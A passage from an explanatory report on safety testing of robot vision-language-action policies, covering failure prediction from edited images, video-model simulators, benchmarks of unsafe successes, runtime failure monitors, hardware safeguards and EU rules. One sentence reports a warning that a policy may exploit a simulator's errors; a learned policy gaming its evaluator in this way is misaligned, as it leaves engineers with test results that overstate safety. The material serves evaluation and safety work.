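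Part of the loss may come from the test itself. TBD-VLA kept about 68% of its normal success at all three strengths of blur, and π0.5 kept 76.8% under both brightness and shadow changes. A real effect of blur or brightness should usually grow with its strength. One possible cause of these matching results is the limit of 220 steps per episode, which is short for LIBERO's long tasks. Those tasks make up a quarter of the total, so if the limit stopped them in the altered runs but not in the normal ones, success would level off near 75% even under harmless changes. Chen and colleagues say the limit applied to all the policies but don't discuss this possibility.

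None of these benchmarks compares frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same policy. They can show that a policy fails under low light, for example, but not whether its encoder caused the failure.

### Predicting failure from edited photographs

A simulator needs a model of the workplace, which can take months to build. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) avoids building one by editing photographs from the robot's cameras. Its method, RoboART, predicts how often a policy will succeed under a change not yet tried on the robot. RoboART needs images from normal operation and the policy's normal success rate, R.

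1. Engineers choose a change, such as a blue tablecloth, and an image-editing model applies it to photographs taken at the start of normal episodes. It makes four versions of each, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects all four.
2. The policy processes each edited image o into internal features φ(o), which combine the camera images, the joint readings and the instruction. The anomaly score s(o) is the average cosine distance from φ(o) to the k most similar normal images:

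   s(o) = (1/k) Σᵢ [1 − cos(φ(o), φ(oᵢ))]

3. The engineers calculate the same score for n normal images that they kept out of training, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)R⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Every edited image with a score above τ counts as an anomaly. If a share α of them are anomalies, the predicted success rate is 1 − α.

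Suppose a policy normally succeeds 65% of the time and the engineers have 200 validation images. Then (200 + 1) × 0.65 = 130.65, so the threshold is the 131st-lowest score. The other 69 images, or 34.5%, score above it, which roughly matches the policy's normal failure rate of 35%. If 72 of 100 images with a blue tablecloth exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate is 1 − 0.72 = 28%, down from 65%.

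Step 3 is a form of conformal prediction. It sets the threshold from past scores so that a new normal image is guaranteed to have at most a 35% chance of exceeding it. This guarantee doesn't cover the edited images. Majumdar and colleagues tested on a real arm the hypothesis that the edited images' anomaly rate equals the failure rate.

The researchers trained two policies on more than 3,000 grasping demonstrations. Both used pretrained vision transformers as encoders, but the paper doesn't specify whether these were frozen. They then ran more than 500 trials under twelve changes: three colours of light, three table colours, four added objects, a person near the table and a different table height.

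| Policy | Rank correlation between predicted and real success | Average error in predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Combined with a conventional motion planner | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Standard diffusion policy | 0.7 | 0.19 |

Majumdar and colleagues describe both errors as roughly within the noise of 20 trials per condition. But chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.1, so the predictions for the second policy were probably less accurate than this description implies.

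Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing unusually close made almost no difference. This was surprising because the demonstrations had included many object positions, and a nearby person might seem more likely to confuse the policy. RoboART correctly predicted that the height would matter far more. The researchers then collected about 100 demonstrations under each of the three changes predicted to reduce success most. Further training on these demonstrations raised success under those changes two- to sevenfold, and it also helped with other colours of light and table.

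The trials measured only whether the robot grasped the object, so the person's small effect on success doesn't show that the robot was safe around people.

### A hazard that the features don't show

RoboART measures distance in the policy's own features, so it misses any hazard that the encoder misses. If the encoder gives the glass jar from the earlier example the same features as a can, the edited images get the same anomaly scores as the originals. About 35% of them still exceed the threshold, so the predicted success rate stays at 65%.

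Calculating the distances with a second, unrelated encoder could reveal some of these cases. A jar that looks ordinary in CLIP's features but unusual in DINOv2's would be worth a real trial. Nobody appears to have tested this addition to RoboART, and it would miss any case that looks ordinary in both encoders' features.

The method has other gaps. Editing the lighting doesn't move the shadows, and the editing model alters each camera's image separately, so the views may contradict each other. The images come only from the start of an episode, before the robot has made any mistakes. They also don't show that an object is heavier if it looks the same. The threshold also fails for very good policies. With 200 validation images and a normal success rate of 100%, the threshold would have to be the 201st score, which doesn't exist, so the method would flag nothing and predict perfect success under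 every change.

### Video models as simulators

A world model that generates video can be used to test the policy beyond the first image. In a closed-loop test, the model generates images of the result of each planned movement, and the policy reacts to them as it would to images from a real camera. If the policy fails to detect a glass jar, a good world model would still show the arm knocking the jar over, so the test doesn't share the policy's blind spots in the way RoboART does.

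*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator for testing robot policies, built from Google DeepMind's Veo 2 video model. The researchers compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a two-armed robot's policy. The simulator ranked the policies accurately in normal scenes, but its predicted success rates were too low. The policies were trained end to end, so the results don't concern frozen encoders.

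For the best policy, the researchers also edited the first image to add a coloured cloth, small or large soft toys, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would lower the success rate most, followed by the cloth and then the toys. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but four kinds of change are too few to rule out chance. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it moved toward a familiar banana instead.

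The same system can search for dangerous behaviour without endangering anyone. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. Both failures happened again when the researchers set up the scenes with real props. These examples show that such failures occur, but the paper doesn't report how often.

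Video models make their own mistakes, especially during contact. In one of Veo's videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The episodes lasted only eight seconds, and people had to score them. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a more dangerous error, in which world models show failed grasps as successful. Its improved model reduced the average error in predicted success from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than a real robot.

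A model can rank policies well and still be wrong about individual runs. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, each tested on the same 90 sessions. In *WorldLine* (2026), the best of several simulators was right only 74% of the time about whether a single run had succeeded. Errors on individual runs can cancel out in an average over 90 sessions, but not when an engineer is looking for one rare collision.

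These last three tests also gave the world model a complete sequence of actions in advance. The policy never had to respond to the generated images, so the tests can't show how its errors build up. The relevant test for a policy with a frozen encoder is closed-loop, where the policy does respond to those images. However, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator adjusted to familiar policies may still misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits the simulator's errors. A policy with a newly swapped encoder could easily reach new situations.

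### Successful runs that cause damage

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) records what happens on the way to the goal in two existing simulated benchmarks. It leaves the tasks unchanged and checks each run against up to eight rules. A run is unsafe if, for example, the robot presses on something with more than 200 newtons of force, moves another object by more than 5 mm, or tilts a carried object by more than 15°. A rule doesn't apply where the task requires breaking it, such as tilting a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

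On LIBERO, 15 policies had average success rates above 90%, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. GR00T N1.7 succeeded more often than OpenVLA (94.2% of runs against 69.4%), but its runs were safe less often (72.0% against 77.4%). In the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, each policy broke a rule in 38% to 56% of its successful runs.

To distinguish a light knock from a crash, the researchers score how far a run exceeds each limit:

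severity = min(1, excess over the limit / scale)

For contact force the scale is also 200 newtons, so a push of 250 newtons scores 0.25 and one of 400 newtons or more scores 1. Each run's score is that of its worst violation. The kitchen results show why frequency and severity both matter. π0 had the fewest unsafe successes of nine policies, but its violations were the most severe.

The rates depend heavily on the limits. Moving a salt shaker 6 mm can count as a violation but injures no one. On one kitchen task, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, so the task itself may require contact. Simulated forces are also imprecise. On LIBERO, forces above the limit typically lasted a single control step, so Suh and colleagues' measure of sustained force, which requires five steps in a row, could miss many of these impacts.

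In a small trial on a real SO-101 arm, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe (95% confidence interval about 6% to 34%). The trial checked only two of the eight rules. Fan and colleagues tested policies as their developers released them and didn't examine whether a frozen encoder makes unsafe success more likely.

Labels that mark runs as safe or unsafe can also help improve a policy. In one experiment, π0.5 was trained to prefer safe successful runs over unsafe successful runs from the same starting position. Averaged over three training runs, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%.

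Other benchmarks define harm differently, so safety rates from different benchmarks can't be compared. According to Fan and colleagues, LIBERO-Safety uses new tasks and counts a run as successful only if it is also safe, ForesightSafety-VLA adds up penalties for violations over a run, and OopsieVerse tracks mechanical, heat and liquid damage to each object. SafeVLA-Bench's scenes contain no people, so its results don't measure the risk of hitting someone.

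### What twenty trials can show

If a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 46% to 88%, so its true failure rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 54%.

Testing more conditions produces more false alarms. If a policy's true success rate is 65% under every condition, it will still succeed in ten or fewer of 20 trials about 12% of the time. Among twelve harmless changes, one or two would therefore seem to cut success to 50% or less.

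Rare harms need far more trials. If nothing harmful happens in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit p on the probability of harm satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a policy causes no harm in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability of harm per trial is still about 1%. At that rate, a robot that handles 500 objects a day would cause about five harmful events a day. Reducing the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without harm.

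The independence of the trials matters here, as it did in the earlier example of the warehouse in low sun. Thirty trials in each of ten rooms would give better evidence of how the policy performs in new rooms than 300 trials in one room.

Engineers can compare two policies more precisely by running both from the same starting positions and counting only the pairs in which one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose that in 50 pairs, policy A alone succeeds 12 times and policy B alone succeeds twice. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. If the engineers ignored the pairing and compared only total successes, say 35 against 25, the figure would be about 7%.

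*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports LIBERO-Plus results for two versions of a new policy and their respective baselines, all tested on the same 1,506 variants. Under camera changes, one version succeeded 71 times where its baseline failed and failed 9 times where its baseline succeeded, which is clear evidence of an improvement. For the other version, the counts were 31 and 28, which is no evidence either way.

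### A test sequence for encoder dependence

The following sequence combines the methods above. Nobody appears to have validated it as a whole. The example is a warehouse arm that packs jars and whose policy uses a frozen encoder.

1. List the conditions that the robot will meet, with numbers where possible. For the warehouse, these might include 50 to 2,000 lux of light, low sun through the doors, new labels, wet jars and a worker's hand in the box. The list should also cover camera faults and, if the robot responds to people or pictures of them, the bias audits described earlier. Decide at this stage what counts as harm and how much of it would rule out deployment.

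2. Screen the conditions offline. Photograph as many as possible, run the encoder tests from the previous section, and use RoboART to predict which changes will do the most damage. Repeat the distance calculation with an unrelated encoder to look for hazards that the robot's own encoder doesn't register. A good result doesn't replace the hardware trials.

3. Simulate the dangerous cases and the combinations. A physics simulator is the better choice for forces and dropped jars, while a closed-loop video model can start from photographs of the real warehouse. Begin some runs after a mistake, for instance with a jar already on its side. Check a sample of the predictions on the robot before relying on the rest.

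4. Run paired trials on the robot with three policies: the original, a version with the same encoder fine-tuned, and a version with a different frozen encoder. Train all three on the same demonstrations, more than once if possible, because training runs vary. Use marked starting positions, random order and identical camera settings, and replace the worker's hand with a dummy that measures force.

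   The comparison that matters is how much each policy loses when the condition changes. The table shows invented results from 50 trials per cell.

   | Policy | Normal light | Low sun | Loss |
   |---|---|---|---|
   | Original frozen encoder | 45 | 25 | 20 |
   | Same encoder, fine-tuned | 46 | 27 | 19 |
   | Different frozen encoder | 44 | 42 | 2 |

Based on the comparisons described earlier, the original encoder's pretraining is the likely cause here, and fine-tuning on these demonstrations doesn't fix it. If all three policies had lost about 20, the cause would more likely be the demonstrations, the camera or the policy head.

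5. Score harms in every trial, including the successful ones. Record peak force, drops, damage to other objects, wrong choices and failures to stop, using sensors fast enough to catch a brief impact. Report the number of events together with the upper limit, since "no injuries" means little after 20 trials. A replacement encoder that raises success but presses harder on the dummy hand isn't an improvement.

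6. Set limits of use from the results. If the arm fails in low sun, the warehouse can fit blinds or stop it at those hours. If nobody has tested glass jars, the robot shouldn't handle them. At 300 harmless trials per condition, ten conditions need 3,000 trials and still leave a possible risk of 1% in each, so testing alone can't justify letting the arm move at full force beside a worker.

7. Retest after any change to the encoder, the image software, the cameras, the gripper or the policy head. Keep a fixed set of scenes for comparison with earlier versions, including every scene that has ever caused a harmful event. Add new scenes each time as well, because engineers who repair a policy until it passes the old ones may have fixed only those.

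## Safeguards during operation and the rules for learned perception

A robot can complete 300 trials without causing harm and still have a 1% risk of harm, so it also needs safeguards that act while it is working. Some monitor the policy's features or outputs for signs of trouble. Others, such as force limits and safety scanners, don't depend on the policy.

### From features to an alarm

A runtime monitor computes a score at every step and compares it with a threshold. If the score is too high, the robot slows down, stops, backs away or asks a person for help.

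*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor for VLAs. A small network g converts the policy's last-layer features e into a number at each step, and the monitor adds these numbers up:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

The function σ keeps each number between 0 and 1. The network learns from runs people have labelled as successes or failures, and conformal prediction sets the threshold. Suppose a normal step adds 0.05, a step after a missed grasp adds 0.6, and the threshold is 3. If the gripper misses after 20 normal steps, the score is 1 at the miss and passes the threshold four steps later. If each step is half a second of movement, the alarm comes two seconds after the miss.

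The monitor's average AUROC was 0.78 on simulated tasks it had not trained on, where guessing would give 0.5. The computation takes less than a millisecond. The tests used VLAs fine-tuned on robot data, including OpenVLA with its fine-tuned encoder, so they don't show how well the method works with frozen encoders.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, which predicts failures without needing examples of them. It measures how unfamiliar the features are and how widely the policy's proposed movements vary. To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER uses a network trained on features from successful runs to reproduce the output of a fixed random network. A large error suggests that the current features are new. FIPER adds up each score over recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high.

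On five tasks, two of them with real robots, FIPER caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. The average alarm came 30% of the way through the time allowed. When a single high score was enough to trigger the alarm, FIPER caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. Even at the 35% rate, if a robot succeeded in 95 of 100 runs, FIPER would raise about 33 false alarms and four or five correct ones.

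Other monitors use different signals. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the policy's output actions and reports a 9% lead in early-detection AUROC on unseen tasks. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) breaks the policy's internal activity into parts with names such as "gripper closing next", so that each alarm comes with a possible explanation. With π0.5 in simulation, this monitor had an AUROC of 0.991. A monitor that used the same activity without separating it had a similar AUROC, 0.988, but raised twice as many false alarms.

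### A clock as a failure detector

A monitor can do well on some of these scores just by waiting. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that only counts steps. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. In PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the step counter scored 97.1% and FIPER scored 71.2%.

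The clock does well because a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while every failed PushT run continues to the limit of 38 steps. An alarm set shortly before the limit catches all the failures and goes off in few successful runs, but it comes too late to be much use. On a measure that rewards early alarms, the clock never did significantly better than FIPER. However, among runs still in progress a quarter of the way through, FIPER's balanced accuracy was only 53% to 67% on the four tasks with enough data, compared with 50% for guessing.

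Li and colleagues also measured what camera images add to a monitor that already has the elapsed time, the robot's state and its actions. In 1,248 simulated episodes with GR00T N1.7, the images raised AUROC by 0.0035, far short of the 0.02 gain that the researchers had decided in advance would be useful. The actions may already contain some visual information, since the policy computes them from images. The researchers kept the whole policy unchanged during the test but don't say whether its encoder was frozen during training.

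### How many false alarms a robot can afford

An accurate alarm is useful only if the robot can still do something about the problem. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restarted failed simulated runs from saved points to see which the robot could have rescued. Of 66 failures by OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 had any point from which the policy was likely to succeed if it carried on. In those 14, the last such point came at a median of step 44 out of 220. A monitor that watched for a lack of movement sounded at step 133 on average.

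The researchers also calculated when stopping a run and starting again saves time overall. They counted the time of a typical successful run as a tenth of a reset. Stopping a doomed run immediately saves about 0.23 resets, while a false alarm adds about 1.24, including the repeated attempt. In 1,000 runs with 137 failures, a perfect detector would save 31 resets, and 25 false alarms would cancel that out. The monitor is therefore useful only if it interrupts less than 2.9% of the successful runs. Across two policies, this limit was between 2.0% and 3.3%. A monitor modelled on SAFE and set for a 5% false-alarm rate had a rate of 26.5% on held-out tasks.

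These limits account only for time and resets. If each failure also did damage equivalent to two resets, and an immediate stop prevented that damage, the same calculation would allow false alarms in about 23% of successful runs. The monitor can therefore reasonably be far more sensitive on a robot that handles glass near people than on one that sorts foam blocks.

### Stopping with a load in the gripper

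Stopping can itself cause harm. An arm that brakes hard while carrying something needs a stronger grip than one that moves steadily. If the arm brakes horizontally, parallel to the finger surfaces, the squeezing force must satisfy

F ≥ m √(g² + a²) / 2μ

where a is the deceleration. The 400-gram can from the earlier example, with μ = 0.4, needs about 5 newtons in steady movement. If the arm stops from 1 m/s in a tenth of a second, it needs 7. A gripper set to 6 newtons would therefore drop the can during the stop. Braking over half a second keeps the can in the gripper, but the arm then travels 25 cm before it stops, compared with 5 cm.

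An arm that stops while pressing on something may keep pressing. If the gripper has trapped a hand, the safe response is to open it or back away, but opening a gripper that holds a heavy load could drop the load on someone's foot. In *RESCUE*, a scripted retreat paused the arm, lowered and released the object if the gripper was closed, and then backed away. With this script, the robot could have rescued 33 of 66 OpenVLA-OFT failures, compared with 14 without it. With a deliberately weakened policy, the number fell from 51 to 41 of 87. The experiments didn't model damage from a dropped load.

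### Monitors with the policy's blind spots

If a frozen encoder gives a glass door and an open doorway the same features, neither the policy head nor a monitor that reads only those features can tell them apart. Like RoboART's predictions, FIPER's unfamiliarity score has this limit, because the monitor reuses the policy's encoder and keeps it frozen. Römer and colleagues chose this design because unfamiliar features are a better sign of failure than unfamiliar pixels, and because the monitor can then learn from few runs. It also helps the monitor ignore harmless changes that don't affect the policy.

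Monitoring the policy's actions doesn't solve the problem, because a policy that mistakes the door for a doorway can plan the same smooth path every time, with no sign of uncertainty. The robot's movements and joint readings may reveal the failure, but only after it has hit the door. No published experiment appears to have compared monitors that share the policy's features with monitors that use a different encoder on hazards that the policy's encoder misses.

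### Vision-language models as collision monitors

A separate vision-language model could watch the robot instead. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests this with TouchSafeBench, which is built from 2,940 simulated episodes in which a robot and a person share a home. The models saw three moments from each clip. One task was to say whether the robot was safe, touching its surroundings or touching the person, and the other was to predict whether a collision was about to happen.

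The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each answer and averages over the three answers. GPT-5.5 was best at recognising a current collision, with 56.2 out of 100, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at predicting one, with 51.2. A human expert with all the available camera views scored 74.1 and 75.3 on the same tasks.

Across all input types, the models recognised an average of 39% of collisions with the person and only 21.5% of collisions with walls or furniture. They often described the nearby wall correctly but didn't connect it to the position of the robot's body. Adding depth images didn't reliably help.

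The models also raised many false alarms. With all the cameras, GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 74% of near misses, where the robot and the person were close but didn't touch, compared with 22% for the human expert. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model trained for robotics, brought the rate down to 14% with one type of depth image, but its overall scores were no better. On real recordings of a robot among people, GPT-5.5 distinguished safe distances from near-collisions no better than chance.

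A model that takes a second to answer would also warn too late, because the clips of imminent human collisions ended 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before contact. The results date from May 2026 and cover only three models, and newer ones may do better.

### Contact on successful journeys

Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, measured collisions by simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings. Their benchmark, VLN-SAFE, runs six published policies under two rules for collisions. Under the usual "sliding" rule, a robot that drives into a wall slides along it. Under "blocking", it stays where it is.

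The researchers then added a guard that works separately from the policy. It checks each forward step against a depth image and the robot's record of its own movements. If the step would bring the robot within 5 cm of an obstacle, or if the same step has already failed, the guard usually turns the robot towards a clear path, moves it forward and returns control to the policy. The table shows the results on the main benchmark of 1,839 episodes.

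| Policy | Success, sliding | Successes with contact, sliding | Success, blocking | Success, blocking with guard | Collision steps removed, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 56.8% | 31.4% | 60.7% | 62% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 57.4% | 83% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 40.2% | 41.5% | 52.2% | 86% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 38.5% | 27.7% | 50.1% | 97% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 40.9% | 12.1% | 24.7% | 98% |
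| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 41.5% | 10.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

OmniNav reached its goal most often but also had the highest share of successful runs that involved contact. On a second benchmark with longer routes, that share was 78% to 79% for the two policies tested.

A collision step is any forward command that the simulator cuts short because of an obstacle, so a robot that pushes against one wall 20 times records 20 collision steps. The guard mostly ended this repeated pushing. The number of separate collisions fell sharply only for StreamVLN. It stayed about the same for ETP-R1 and rose for the other three policies, including from 3.4 to 6.3 per episode for OmniNav. With the guard, about a third of ETP-R1's successes under blocking still included contact.

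Under the sliding rule, the guard removed 58% to 88% of collision steps from the four policies tested and barely changed their success rates. The share of all episodes that succeeded without contact rose by 4 to 12 percentage points.

Depth and movement history predicted collisions better than the policies' own outputs. For collisions within the next three movements, AUROC was 0.76 to 0.83 for depth, 0.86 to 0.98 for movement history, and 0.30 to 0.67 for measures such as the policy's uncertainty. But movement history is useful only after a first failed step. Pham and colleagues didn't test the policies' internal features, and they don't specify which policies had frozen vision encoders.

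VLN-SAFE doesn't measure force or damage, and its simulated buildings contain no moving people. Nobody has tested the guard on a physical robot, where a depth camera may see through a glass door.

### Safeguards that don't use the encoder

Safety-rated devices are built so that a fault in the device also leads to a safe state, usually a stop. A laser scanner, for example, measures distances around the robot and triggers a stop when something enters a set zone. The zone has to allow for the time the robot takes to stop. If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 80 cm in that time, and an arm moving towards them at 1 m/s covers another 30 cm before it stops. The zone must therefore extend at least 1.1 m, plus a margin for measurement error.

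The scanner works even if the policy's encoder misses the person completely. But neither the scanner nor a force limit detects whether the robot is doing the right task.

| Harm | Force and speed limits | Safety-rated scanner | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm hits a person | Reduce the force of the impact | Prevents it if the person crosses the zone in time | Helps only if someone presses it in time |
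| The gripper crushes an object | Help only if the limit is below the object's strength | Doesn't help | Usually too late |
| The gripper drops its load | Lower speed reduces the risk, but a low grip limit can cause a drop | Can cause a drop by triggering a hard stop | Can cause a drop |
| The robot brings cleaning fluid instead of water | Don't help | Doesn't help | Helps only if someone notices the mistake |
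| The robot treats people differently because of their appearance | Don't help | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

Catching a wrong bottle requires a different kind of check, such as a barcode scan or a person's confirmation before the handover. These checks shouldn't rely on the encoder that chose the bottle.

### What the law and voluntary standards require

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Wang and colleagues, who cite the 2011 edition, say that it and a companion document cover speed, force, distance from people, and protective and emergency stops. The 2025 edition includes the companion document's material on robots that work alongside people. The 2025 edition's published scope mentions neither machine learning nor pretrained vision models. A learned component with a safety function would therefore have to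 meet the same reliability requirements as any other component with that function.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, is binding law in the EU. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to a guide by the safety-equipment maker Pilz (2023). An outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Regulation on machinery products*. The regulation also requires a self-evolving control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.

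It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a frozen encoder, which doesn't change after training. Cristal Standards (2025), a vendor's blog with no legal authority, presents one reading in which training counts as evolution, so most machine-learning components would qualify. On a narrower reading, only systems that keep learning during use would qualify.

The assessment rule also applies only to components that perform a safety function. If a scanner and force limits protect people, the encoder that chooses and locates objects may fall outside the rule, even though its errors can lead the robot to hand someone the wrong bottle. The manufacturer must still assess the risks of the whole machine.

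The EU AI Act is also law, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed how it applies to robots by moving machinery to a part of the Act where the technical obligations for high-risk AI don't apply directly (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Until AI standards specific to machinery exist, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply with the Machinery Regulation, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

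The Act's high-risk obligations apply from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in products that it still covers directly, such as medical devices. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, they apply from 2 December 2027. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) lists both dates. The obligations include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, and suitable accuracy and robustness.

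None of the three documents sets a specific safety test for a reused pretrained encoder. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely, which could include the encoder's version. The AI Act comes closest to addressing reuse. Its Annex IV requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to describe any third-party pretrained systems and how the developer used or modified them. That duty doesn't apply directly to a robot arm that the EU regulates only as machinery.
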